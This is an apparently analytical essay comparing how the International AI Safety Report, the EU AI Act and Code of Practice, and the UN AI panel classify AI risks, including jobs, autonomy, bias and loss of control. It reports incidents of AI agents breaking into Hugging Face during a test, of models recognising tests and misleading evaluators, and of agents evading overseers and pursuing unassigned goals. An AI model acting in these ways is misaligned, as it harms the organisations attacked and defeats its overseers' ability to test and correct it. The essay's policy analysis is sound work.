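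Harm from a misconfigured test is hard to classify as a malfunction. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced breaches of three real organisations to evaluations it had set up wrongly. In a typical hacking test, staff tell a model to attack a practice target. If they leave the model connected to the wrong network, it may follow its instructions perfectly and attack a real company. In that case, the staff made the mistake. "Malfunction" fits only if the system includes the test environment and the people who run it, but most of the Report's remedies for malfunctions concern the model and the software around it.

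Companion chatbots, which developers design for emotional engagement, are harder still to classify. Suppose a lonely man talks to one every night for a year. The company has tuned it to keep people talking, and he becomes dependent on it, stops seeing his friends and grows more depressed. Nobody wanted to hurt him, so this isn't malicious use. The chatbot also worked as its developer and user intended, so by the glossary's definition the harm isn't a malfunction either.

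Bengio and colleagues discuss such harms in two places. Their discussion of manipulation, under malicious use, includes the unintended effects of products that companies have optimised for engagement. They also discuss companion chatbots under risks to human autonomy, which they class as systemic. Some studies have found that heavy use of these chatbots is associated with greater loneliness and emotional dependence, while others have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. Nobody has clearly shown that they cause any particular mental health problem.

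If the company learns that its design harms some users and keeps it anyway, the causal story changes. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* includes companies that chose profit over controlling pollution among its examples of intentional causes. Those companies presumably didn't want to pollute, but they knew they were doing it. Malicious use in the Report's sense seems to also require that someone use AI in order to cause harm. Harm that a company foresees and tolerates for revenue therefore doesn't clearly fit under either malicious use or malfunctions.

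The same gap came up in comments on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. One commenter read the post to mean that much of the risk of an AI catastrophe could come from negligence, which lies between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone when a company has released a product. People call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah is right about usage, but the disagreement shows that people who use the same terms can still disagree about who is at fault.

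### Coding the parts separately

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks, records cause and intent separately. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) collects 777 risks from 43 existing classifications and codes each on three points: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each point also has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or don't fit. A second scheme sorts the same risks by subject, such as privacy or misinformation.

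"Intentional" has an unusual meaning here. It covers any harm that is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it can apply to an AI system as well as to a person. A coder might enter the cases above like this:

| Case | The Report's category | Cause | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | Malicious use | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| Hugging Face break-in | Malfunction, though the act was a cyberattack | AI | Intentional | Testing |
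| Misconfigured test | Malfunction, loosely | Human | Unintentional | Testing |
| Companion chatbot | Malicious use or systemic risk | AI or human | Unintentional | After deployment |

The repository gives the two testing incidents different codes, whereas the Report would label both as malfunctions. Stopping agents from breaking into a company to learn about their test requires different precautions from stopping staff from connecting a test to the wrong network. The repository's timing column is also useful here, because governments and companies rely on testing to catch dangerous models before release, and in both incidents the testing itself caused the harm. The column has no separate code for testing, so a coder would have to choose "before deployment" or, for a model already on sale, perhaps "other".

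The repository's more precise grid of codes is harder for a minister to remember than three categories, and it doesn't settle who is responsible either. Entering "AI" as the cause of the Hugging Face break-in identifies only the last step, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to. Their structural perspective doesn't provide a separate third category, though. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents, and that some are neither. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes.

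### Whether guiding remedies is enough

One defence of the Report's categories is that they only need to help policymakers find remedies. Bengio and colleagues present them as a way to analyse different mechanisms of harm, and a case that falls under two headings calls for two sets of measures. The defence works for ordinary cases. Vetting customers and screening orders for synthetic DNA can hinder someone who wants to make a biological weapon, while better training and a connection to reliable sources may make a chatbot less likely to invent a legal precedent. Neither set of measures addresses the other problem.

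The Report makes only limited use of the categories when it discusses remedies. It briefly discusses possible mitigations for each risk, but its chapter on risk management is organised by type of measure: company practices, technical safeguards, openly available models and societal resilience. Many of these measures apply to both categories. Before a release, a company may test a model both for its knowledge of pathogens and for its ability to evade oversight, and monitoring can reveal a criminal user or a misbehaving agent. If remedies overlap this much, the boundary between the categories matters less for choosing among them than the defence implies.

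The malfunction label is somewhat useful for the Hugging Face break-in because it directs attention to how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents. The usual measures against malicious users would not have addressed the problem, since the account holder was OpenAI itself. The label fits the misconfigured test less well, because the remedy is a safer procedure for staff, and looking for a fault in the model could distract from it.

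The defence fails for companion chatbots, which can cause harm without a malicious user or a malfunction. The plausible remedies are limits on designs that encourage dependence, protection for vulnerable users and liability for companies that ignore evidence of harm. Policymakers could arrive at these through the Report's discussion of human autonomy, but the Report identifies the central challenges there as missing data and a lack of long-term studies. Policymakers would have to decide for themselves whether the company is responsible, and that decision largely determines which remedies they would choose.

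## Systemic risks and the two meanings of the term

"Systemic risk" is best known as a term from finance, where it means the danger that one institution's failure will spread to others through their connections. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, an American money-market fund that held its debt could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors in similar funds panicked and withdrew their money. Companies that depended on those funds for short-term loans, including many that had never done business with Lehman, then found it hard to borrow.

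AI policy uses the term in two other senses. In the International AI Safety Report, systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of AI. In the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can exist before the public has used them. The Report used to list the danger that hospitals and banks relying on the same model could all fail at once, which a bank regulator would also recognise as systemic. The 2026 edition dropped it and covers two systemic risks, to the labour market and to human autonomy.

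### Effects on work

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. A job is exposed if AI systems could do some of its tasks or help with them, so these percentages are not forecasts of job losses.

The effect on exposed workers depends partly on demand. In most workplace experiments, AI raised productivity by 15–30%. A translation agency whose staff work 25% faster can keep them all if cheaper translation attracts enough new customers. Otherwise it can do the same work with fewer people. The effect also depends on which tasks the software takes over. According to one study, automating the more expert parts of a job opens it to more people but lowers the pay, while automating the easier parts raises the pay and reduces the number of jobs.

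There was little sign of general job losses by the end of 2025. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. The effects were concentrated in particular occupations and age groups. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. In the most exposed American occupations, employment fell among younger workers but held steady or rose among older ones.

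More recent evidence fits this pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap can exist without widespread displacement, because firms that stop hiring beginners hurt a small group badly but barely change total national employment.

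Most of these studies measure how exposed an occupation is to AI, not how much its workers use it, because data on use by occupation are scarce. That makes it hard to separate AI's effect from other causes of weak hiring, such as higher interest rates. Economists also disagree about the future, largely over whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people can, and whether enough new kinds of work will appear. Earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship for displaced workers, but strong wage growth for many others followed.

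### Effects on human autonomy

Autonomy here means the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Some of the Report's evidence is about the skills this requires. Three months after a group of clinicians began using AI to help detect tumours, they were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In a study of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on habits of critical thinking. The clinical result is more convincing because it compares performance before and after the clinicians began using AI. In the other study, people who dislike working through problems may have been keener to use AI.

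People also tend to trust automated advice too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to fix its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Another study found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested.

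The figures on mental health are harder to interpret. OpenAI's data indicate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues convert to roughly 490,000 people. Any group of several hundred million people includes many with psychosis, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made them ill. Some studies also suggest that existing problems lead people to use AI more. Chatbots may still make delusions worse in people who are already vulnerable. Specialist chatbots, though, have produced small to moderate improvements in managing depression.

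Researchers have not agreed on how to define autonomy in people's interactions with AI, so they study parts of it, such as skill, trust or dependence. Nearly all the evidence is about individuals. A more systemic worry is that many small losses of judgement could add up until, for example, too few people were competent to oversee AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities highly speculative and know of no method for measuring them.

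### Harm without a culprit

Suppose a thousand marketing firms each lose a junior copywriter to ordinary turnover. Each manager sees that the remaining staff can do the work with a chatbot, and doesn't advertise the job. Nobody has sacked anyone, and the chatbot did what its developer promised, but there are a thousand fewer openings for graduates that year. An unemployed graduate can't identify a firm that wronged her, or even show that she would have got one of the jobs.

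Asking who caused the harm is not useful here, because each of the thousand managers made a reasonable decision that would have done almost no harm by itself. A fraudster or a faulty product would give investigators somewhere to start. Removing the cause would also remove the benefit, since Bengio and colleagues note that the risks to workers and the gains in productivity often come from the same uses of AI.

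Legal responsibility is similarly hard to assign, because courts struggle to trace harm from AI to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over those who develop the model, build applications on it, deploy them and use them. Bengio and colleagues make this point about AI in general, but it applies most strongly to systemic risks.

A government can still assign someone to deal with the damage. Proposed measures include retraining workers, slowing deployment to give them time to adapt, and "reliance drills", in which an employer tests whether staff depend too heavily on AI. Most of this work would fall to governments, employers and schools, and it may not succeed. Studies of retraining, for instance, have found mixed results.

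Emotional dependence on chatbots fits this account less well than job losses do, because a single company designs each chatbot and could change it. The Report's category therefore includes some harms that arise from thousands of unrelated decisions and others that one company might prevent.

### The EU definition

The AI Act's definition is in Article 3(65), which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes in full. It has three elements:

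1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market. This can be because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

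The third element keeps part of the term's meaning in finance, since a flaw in one model can reach thousands of businesses whose only connection is their supplier. The Act's recitals explain its purpose but aren't binding. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

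The Act ties these risks to models through a separate test in Article 51. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). A test of capabilities alone would cover any leading model, even one with nearly perfect safeguards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must have advanced capabilities and also pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65).

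EU law also has a separate category of "high-risk" systems, which depends mainly on what people use a system for. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives the example of software that evaluates job candidates, which is high-risk because of its use in hiring. The general-purpose model underneath may pose a systemic risk even during training, if it develops the ability to deceive people or get around safety measures. In the Report's sense, though, a model still in training can't yet pose a systemic risk, because nobody has deployed it.

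The two documents may also cover different models. The Report counts adaptable biological models such as AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. The Act requires "significant generality" but does not explain what that means for a model trained on proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that one such model, ESM3, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. ESM3 could still fall outside the rules if regulators decided it wasn't general-purpose.

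After giving their own definition of systemic risks, Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote to the 2026 Report that "the EU AI Act uses the term differently". They describe the EU's sense as covering models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". This summary is fair but loose, because large-scale harm from an ordinary model wouldn't meet the requirement in Article 3(65) that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

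### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves open which dangers a company must actually test for. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills much of that gap in its Safety and Security chapter. The Code is voluntary, and a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the procedure. A company identifies the risks of its model, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and adds safeguards until it judges every risk acceptable. It must always assess four:

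- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise when a model makes attacks or accidents easier. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for someone who wants to design, acquire or use such a weapon.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code's possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
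- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might contribute by finding vulnerabilities or writing the software that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Companies that sign the Code must also look for other systemic risks, using a broad list of examples that includes privacy, public mental health, and concentration of power. The table compares the Code with the eight risks in the 2026 Report.

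| Risk | Category in the 2026 Report | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk, together with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Manipulation | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk, if large-scale or aimed at powerful people |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Specified systemic risk |
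| AI-generated content used for crime | Malicious use | Partly covered by further examples, such as intimate images made without consent |
| Unreliable systems | Malfunction | Possible source of systemic risk |
| Labour market effects | Systemic risk | Not named, though "economic security" is an example |
| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic risk | Not named, though "public mental health" is an example |

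The Report classifies all four of the Code's specified risks as malicious use or malfunctions. The risks that the Report itself calls systemic are not on the Code's compulsory list. They could be included only through the search for other risks, and only if they met the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Job losses would be hard to fit under it, because employers can replace copywriters with a cheap, ordinary model.

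The shared risks don't match exactly either. The Code counts accidents with dangerous pathogens as well as attacks, while the Report deals with biological and chemical risks under malicious use. The Report counts a case as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control. The Code's definition is broader and could include a case where people can't reliably direct a model for a few days and then recover control. The incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is closer to the Code's definition than to the Report's.

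The Act can also be read differently. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a study that asked participants about possible safeguards, divided the Act's systemic risks into four other groups: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety (including weapons), and harmful bias. It had no separate group for loss of control. The Code treats loss of control as a separate risk, but it lists discriminatory bias only among the possible sources of risk and non-discrimination among the further examples, so companies have much more freedom in how they deal with bias.

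### Whether the EU took its list from the Report

The Act cannot have taken its definition from the Report, because the European Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, two months before the Interim Report came out. Recital 110 refers to "international approaches" that had drawn attention to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". The latter phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which suggests that the Act and the Report drew on the same earlier text.

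The Code appeared in July 2025, six months after the Report's first full edition, so it could have cited the Report, but its Safety and Security chapter never names it. The chapter again refers only to "international approaches" to justify the four specified risks, although elsewhere it recommends by name a RAND study on protecting models from theft.

The Report and the chapter overlapped far more in the people involved than in their text. Bengio chaired one of the three working groups listed on the chapter, with Daniel Privitera as a vice-chair, and Marietje Schaake chaired another. Privitera was later a special adviser to Bengio on the 2026 Report, and Schaake was one of its senior advisers. In a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Bengio and his colleagues may well have brought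 the Report's findings into the discussions, but the same people could have supplied the same list without the Report.

The EU doesn't fit neatly on the four-step scale. It attaches duties to several of the Report's risks, which belongs to the third step, but the Act and this chapter of the Code don't reach the first step because neither cites the Report.

### How much the label matters

The difference in wording could show that even the Report's own vocabulary isn't settled. Bengio helped to write a code that classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and seven months later he published a report that classes it as a malfunction. If he can't reconcile the two, governments are unlikely to treat either version as standard. The EU sense also spreads through official statements. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Commission press release that gives chemical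 weapons, biological weapons and loss of control as examples of systemic risk. An official who learned the term from the Commission would expect the Report's "Systemic risks" section to cover these, but it is about jobs.

However, a laboratory that tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen runs much the same experiment however the risk is classified. The Report and the Code agree that advanced AI could assist weapons development, cyberattacks and manipulation, and could escape human control. Such agreement can support regulation for a long time without a common vocabulary. The IPCC and the UN climate treaty, for example, define "climate change" differently.

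For those four risks the second argument is better, because the tests and safeguards are what protect people, but it doesn't help with jobs and autonomy. A government could truthfully say that it regulates the systemic risks of AI, in the EU sense, without having a policy on either. The definition also affects who has to act. The EU ties systemic risk to a model, so the duty falls on the company that provides it. This is practical because the company can test the model and withhold it. The Report's definition ties the risk to deployment across society, so no one in particular is responsible.

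The EU rules reinforce this difference. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Most leading Western developers signed the Code in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act by other means.

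The duties for high-risk systems will apply later than the rules on weapons and loss of control. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties are the part of the Act that applies most directly to workplaces, because they cover software that employers use to choose or manage staff. They will regulate how employers use such software, but not how many people they employ.

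## How the mandate sets the list of risks: the 2026 narrowing and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report has kept the same three categories in every edition, but the list of risks inside them has changed. Bengio's Interim Report of May 2024 had sections on thirteen risks, and the 2025 Report covered the same thirteen under slightly different names. The 2026 Report covers eight. It dropped six sections, on bias, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, and copyright, and added one on human autonomy.

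Some of the three categories were cut more than others. The page counts below run from the start of each section to the start of the next.

| Category | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 risks, 26 pages | 4 risks, 26 pages |
| Malfunctions | 3 risks, 22 pages | 2 risks, 13 pages |
| Systemic risks | 6 risks, 39 pages | 2 risks, 12 pages |

Malicious use lost nothing, so its share of these pages rose from 30% to about half. Systemic risks went from the largest category to the smallest. In 2025, the section on the environment was the longest of the thirteen, at eleven pages, one more than loss of control. A government that relies on the 2026 edition to understand the AI problem will therefore read relatively more about harms with an identifiable attacker and less about harms that build up from many ordinary decisions.

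The Interim Report had a section on technical methods for making AI systems fairer, which also discussed whether fairness was achievable at all, and another on methods for protecting privacy. The 2025 Report had already dropped the separate section on fairness but kept the one on privacy, and the 2026 Report has neither.

The writing team also changed. The 2026 edition's writers don't include Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that language models use; Deborah Raji, known for auditing facial recognition systems for bias; or Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI in the Global South, all of whom helped write the 2025 Report. It is unclear whether they left because the scope changed, since the team turns over between editions anyway.

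A subject that no longer has its own section can still come up elsewhere. The 2026 Report has no section titled "concentration of power", but the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists it in a foreword among the matters the Report reviews.

### The frontier as a dividing line

Bengio and colleagues now focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Despite the name, some of these risks already cause documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

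Bengio explains the change in his foreword. He says it followed "extensive consultation", but not whom the team consulted or what advice it received. He argues that careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier because so much there is uncertain. He also wanted the Report to complement other assessments, including the one the UN's new scientific panel was going to produce. None of these reasons is about the dropped risks themselves, and he doesn't claim, for example, that bias has become rarer or that data centres now use less energy.

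The focus on frontier AI also doesn't explain well which risks the report kept. Fake intimate images kept their section, though a criminal can make them with a cheap, ordinary model. So did manipulation, although the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body that Bengio co-chairs, reports that people can adapt even small open models to be as persuasive as the leading ones. Market concentration was dropped, though it largely concerns the frontier, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Uncertainty doesn't separate the kept risks from the dropped ones either. Environmental effects were dropped, and the UN panel lists them among the gaps in the evidence because there is no standard way to measure them across an AI system's whole life.

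The test works best for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where the worst outcomes depend on what the most capable systems can do. For the other subjects, the writers must have used their judgement. The 2026 Report cites the Bletchley Declaration in support of its focus on the frontier, but acknowledges that the declaration also mentions human rights, fairness and privacy. The declaration also preceded the 2025 Report, which had a longer list, so it can't have required the shorter one.

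### Whose harms count as safety

One objection to the narrower scope is that it makes a political distinction. On this view, "safety" covers dangers that could strike anyone, such as an engineered pandemic, while harms that particular groups already suffer are left for others to study.

The UN panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which between seven and nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into the language has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and patients have been told that they had received intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics. This problem would have fitted naturally in the 2025 Report's section on bias. The 2026 edition could cover it only under reliability, which usually concerns how often a system makes mistakes, whereas the speakers' complaint is that the mistakes are so much worse in their language than in English.

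McNeil (2026) makes the general argument most directly, against the UN panel, whose list of risks is much broader than the Report's. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that choices about what counts as a risk or an opportunity "inevitably reflect underlying political assumptions". A body can weigh evidence without favouring optimists or pessimists and still have made a political choice about which evidence to weigh. If this is true of the panel, it is also true of the Report.

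Officials have made a milder version of the point. In an interview for Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, accepted that risks from leading models matter, but said that AI risks "do not arise only at the frontier" and can appear wherever people deploy a system without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. Vaishnaw, in the same foreword, ties safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Both men used "safety" more broadly than the 2026 edition does, but neither criticised the Report by name, and Gill had been the UN's nominee on its Expert Advisory Panel for the first two publications.

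The choice was political in McNeil's sense, as the objection holds, but it divides the victims less neatly than the objection suggests. The 2026 Report still covers sexual deepfakes and the employment of young people, and the UN panel cites an estimate that 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls. The dangers at the frontier are also unequally shared. The panel considers the Global South especially vulnerable to the misuse of AI, because many countries there have little capacity to limit the damage.

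Bengio would presumably reply that a shorter list allows more careful work and that other bodies can cover the rest. The first point is plausible, since even the shorter list leaves only seven pages for biological and chemical weapons. The second depends on whether anyone has taken over the six subjects. The report of the UN panel, the body Bengio named, treats them very unequally.

| Subject | Pages in the 2025 Report | Treatment by the UN panel in 2026 |
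|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 | Several short passages on discrimination and on the design of AI systems |
| Global research divide | 4 | Two sections on unequal resources and capacity |
| Market concentration | 5 | One section on the few companies that train leading models |
| Environment | 11 | Two short paragraphs, with a fuller brief planned |
| Privacy | 5 | Short passages on surveillance and data collection |
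| Copyright | 5 | Passing mentions |

The division of labour has worked fairly well for inequality between countries and for market power, and badly so far for the environment and copyright. Bengio's team couldn't have known this when they narrowed the scope, because they published nine days before the panel members' terms began. Specialist bodies fill some of the gaps. The International Energy Agency, for example, has published a report on AI's use of energy. But a minister preparing for an AI summit is less likely to see that report, and may conclude that energy isn't part of the problem the summit is meant to solve.

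### How governments designed the UN panel

The Report began as a British commission. The UN panel has a firmer legal basis, because the UN General Assembly created it in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss what to do.

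Governments settled what the panel could examine over successive drafts of the United Nations resolution. In a June 2025 draft, the word "non-military" only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In the next draft, it applied to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" AI outside the military. By the 17 July draft, the activities of the panel and the Dialogue were "limited to the non-military domain", and the final text kept that restriction.

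The Secretary-General recommends the panel's forty members, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, the rules require a balance of gender and geography, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and one co-chair each from a developed and a developing country. The members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

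The appointments in February 2026 were more contentious than the resolution had been. The United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted the vote and asked for developing countries to have a fair part in AI governance.

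The United States objected to the UN as a venue, on the grounds that AI will decide economic and strategic competition between states. The objection did not concern which risks the panel would study, so a shorter list would probably not have resolved it. Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are nevertheless among the panel's forty members.

At their first meeting in March, António Guterres told the UN panel's members that their mandate was "intentionally broad" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). It covered everything from the most advanced systems to effects already visible in societies and economies. The members had about three months to produce a report.

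### Seven domains instead of three categories

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI organised the findings of its July 2026 report into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
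- management, governance and reliability

The UN panel's list covers areas of life and policy, and it includes benefits as well as risks. The Report groups risks by how the harm comes about, in particular whether anyone intended it, while the panel mostly groups its topics by what the technology affects. A ministry of education or health can find its own subject much more easily in the panel's list than in the Report's, but the panel's list is less useful for deciding who is at fault.

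The panel and the Report both focus mainly on general-purpose AI, but the panel also covers software built for one task. The panel describes a system that has screened over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and finds that such tools are easier to regulate in medicine because existing rules fit them.

Both reports include loss of control, but they group it with different risks. The panel treats it as an "alignment" risk, one that arises when an AI system's behaviour diverges from human goals and values. Its other examples are bias, deception and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. By this definition, a recruitment tool that marks women down and an agent that evades its overseers are examples of the same problem. The 2025 Report also grouped bias with loss of control, under malfunctions, but the 2026 Report dropped bias and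 kept loss of control.

The panel adds to the confusion over the word "systemic". It applies the term "systemic risk" to sycophancy and to the conflict or collusion that could occur when many AI agents interact. Neither use matches the Report's definition or the one in the EU's AI Act. The Report covers groups of agents in its category of malfunctions.

Companion chatbots fit the Report's categories badly but clearly belong in the UN panel's domain on autonomy and child safety. The panel describes congressional testimony by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a long involvement with such a chatbot. It also says more than the Report about responsibility. It attributes the harm from manipulation mainly to decisions about design and deployment, such as building a system to keep people engaged, and wants governments to regulate those systems as well as the content they produce.

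That comes close to a recommendation, which the panel's rules forbid. Its description of a UN-based forum as "one promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and AI companies also comes close. In the United Nations transcript of the launch, Bengio and Ressa both declined to say what governments should do. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and that the Dialogue was separate for this reason. The Report is written under a similar rule and has followed it more strictly.

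### The evidence dilemma at the UN

The evidence dilemma is the idea that the panel most clearly took from the International AI Safety Report. The panel uses the term in its executive summary and again in its governance chapter, where it cites the 2026 Report.

Bengio and colleagues gave equal weight to the dangers of acting too early and of waiting too long, but the panel mentions only the second in its summary. In its governance chapter, the panel adds that governments which act now do so with "insufficient scientific grounding", but doesn't mention that a bad rule may be hard to remove. At the launch, Guterres simply told governments not to wait.

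The panel may have had good reason to change the balance, since it considers some mistakes with AI irreversible and had several more months of rapid progress to take into account. But describing only the harm of waiting turns the dilemma into an argument for acting, and a government that learned the term from the UN could easily miss the original warning about the risks of acting too early.

### One chair and two lists

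Bengio led both bodies, and they published five months apart, which suggests that the mandate, rather than the evidence, sets the list of risks. Other people also link the two bodies. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 Report and are members of the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee for the Report's first two publications, and Hoda Heidari, who helped write them, are also on the panel. Gill coordinates the panel's secretariat.

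This comparison is limited evidence that the mandate sets the list of risks, because the Report and the panel differ in other ways too. Bengio has the final say over the Report's scope, but on the panel he is one of forty members and shares the chair. Ressa said at the launch that physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher had taken part, and such a group might have chosen different risks whatever its mandate. She described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because members had to negotiate the most disputed ones. The panel also had some newer evidence, and gives a long account of the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model discovered in the spring of 2026, after Bengio's team had finished writing.

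Comparing the 2025 and 2026 Reports removes most of these difficulties. They had the same chair, the same commission from governments and the same three categories, and 23 of the 24 senior advisers in 2026 had also advised on the previous edition. The list still went from thirteen risks to eight, for reasons that had nothing to do with new findings about the six that lost their sections. The formal mandate hadn't changed, and Bengio had used the same authority a year earlier to publish the longer list. The scope narrowed because he changed his view of how to use that authority, now that a second body was on its way.

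The UN panel's exclusion of military matters is the clearest case of a mandate setting the list of risks. The panel doesn't discuss autonomous weapons. It also leaves out military chemical and biological risks, and discusses those from malicious non-state actors mainly in one short entry on gaps in the evidence. The panel would have had to omit even excellent research on a state's use of AI to develop a pathogen.

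Evidence has more influence on what the experts write once a subject is in scope. Both bodies report that AI models can recognise tests and mislead the people running them, that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that the effects on employment are unsettled. A government that reads both will find few contradictions on these points, but the two bodies define the AI problem differently, so it can choose the definition that suits it.

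### Geneva and Bridgetown

If governments ever settle on a single account of the risks, the UN panel has one advantage over the Report, because it is a standing body with an annual report and a regular audience. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the dates of the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, are 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next annual report will inform the second, in New York in May 2027. The Report has no comparable arrangement, and depends on British support and on whichever government hosts the next summit. The panel's seven domains may therefore outlast the Report's three categories, if only because the UN's regular schedule will keep them in use.

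El Salvador and Estonia co-chair the Dialogue, and the panel has promised to take its outcomes into account and to accept new tasks from member states. This gives governments a regular opportunity to change the list of risks. The American objection threatens the panel's influence, because most of the computing power behind leading models is in the United States, and an account of the problem that the US government ignores will have little effect on the companies that build those models.

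Within months, events turned the UN's attention back to frontier AI. The United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Gill told Goldberg that the reason was growing concern over incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and pursued goals that nobody had given them. These incidents are close to what the Report calls loss of control, so a risk on the Report's shorter list prompted the summit. Gill also said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly that September, up from about 50 the year before. His remark that risks don't arise only at the frontier came from the same interview.

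The organisers didn't intend to negotiate formal rules. *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that Guterres called for an international framework with independent oversight. He also asked for comparable assessments, "common terminology" and help for countries to test AI systems in local conditions.

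## Whether the authors form an epistemic community

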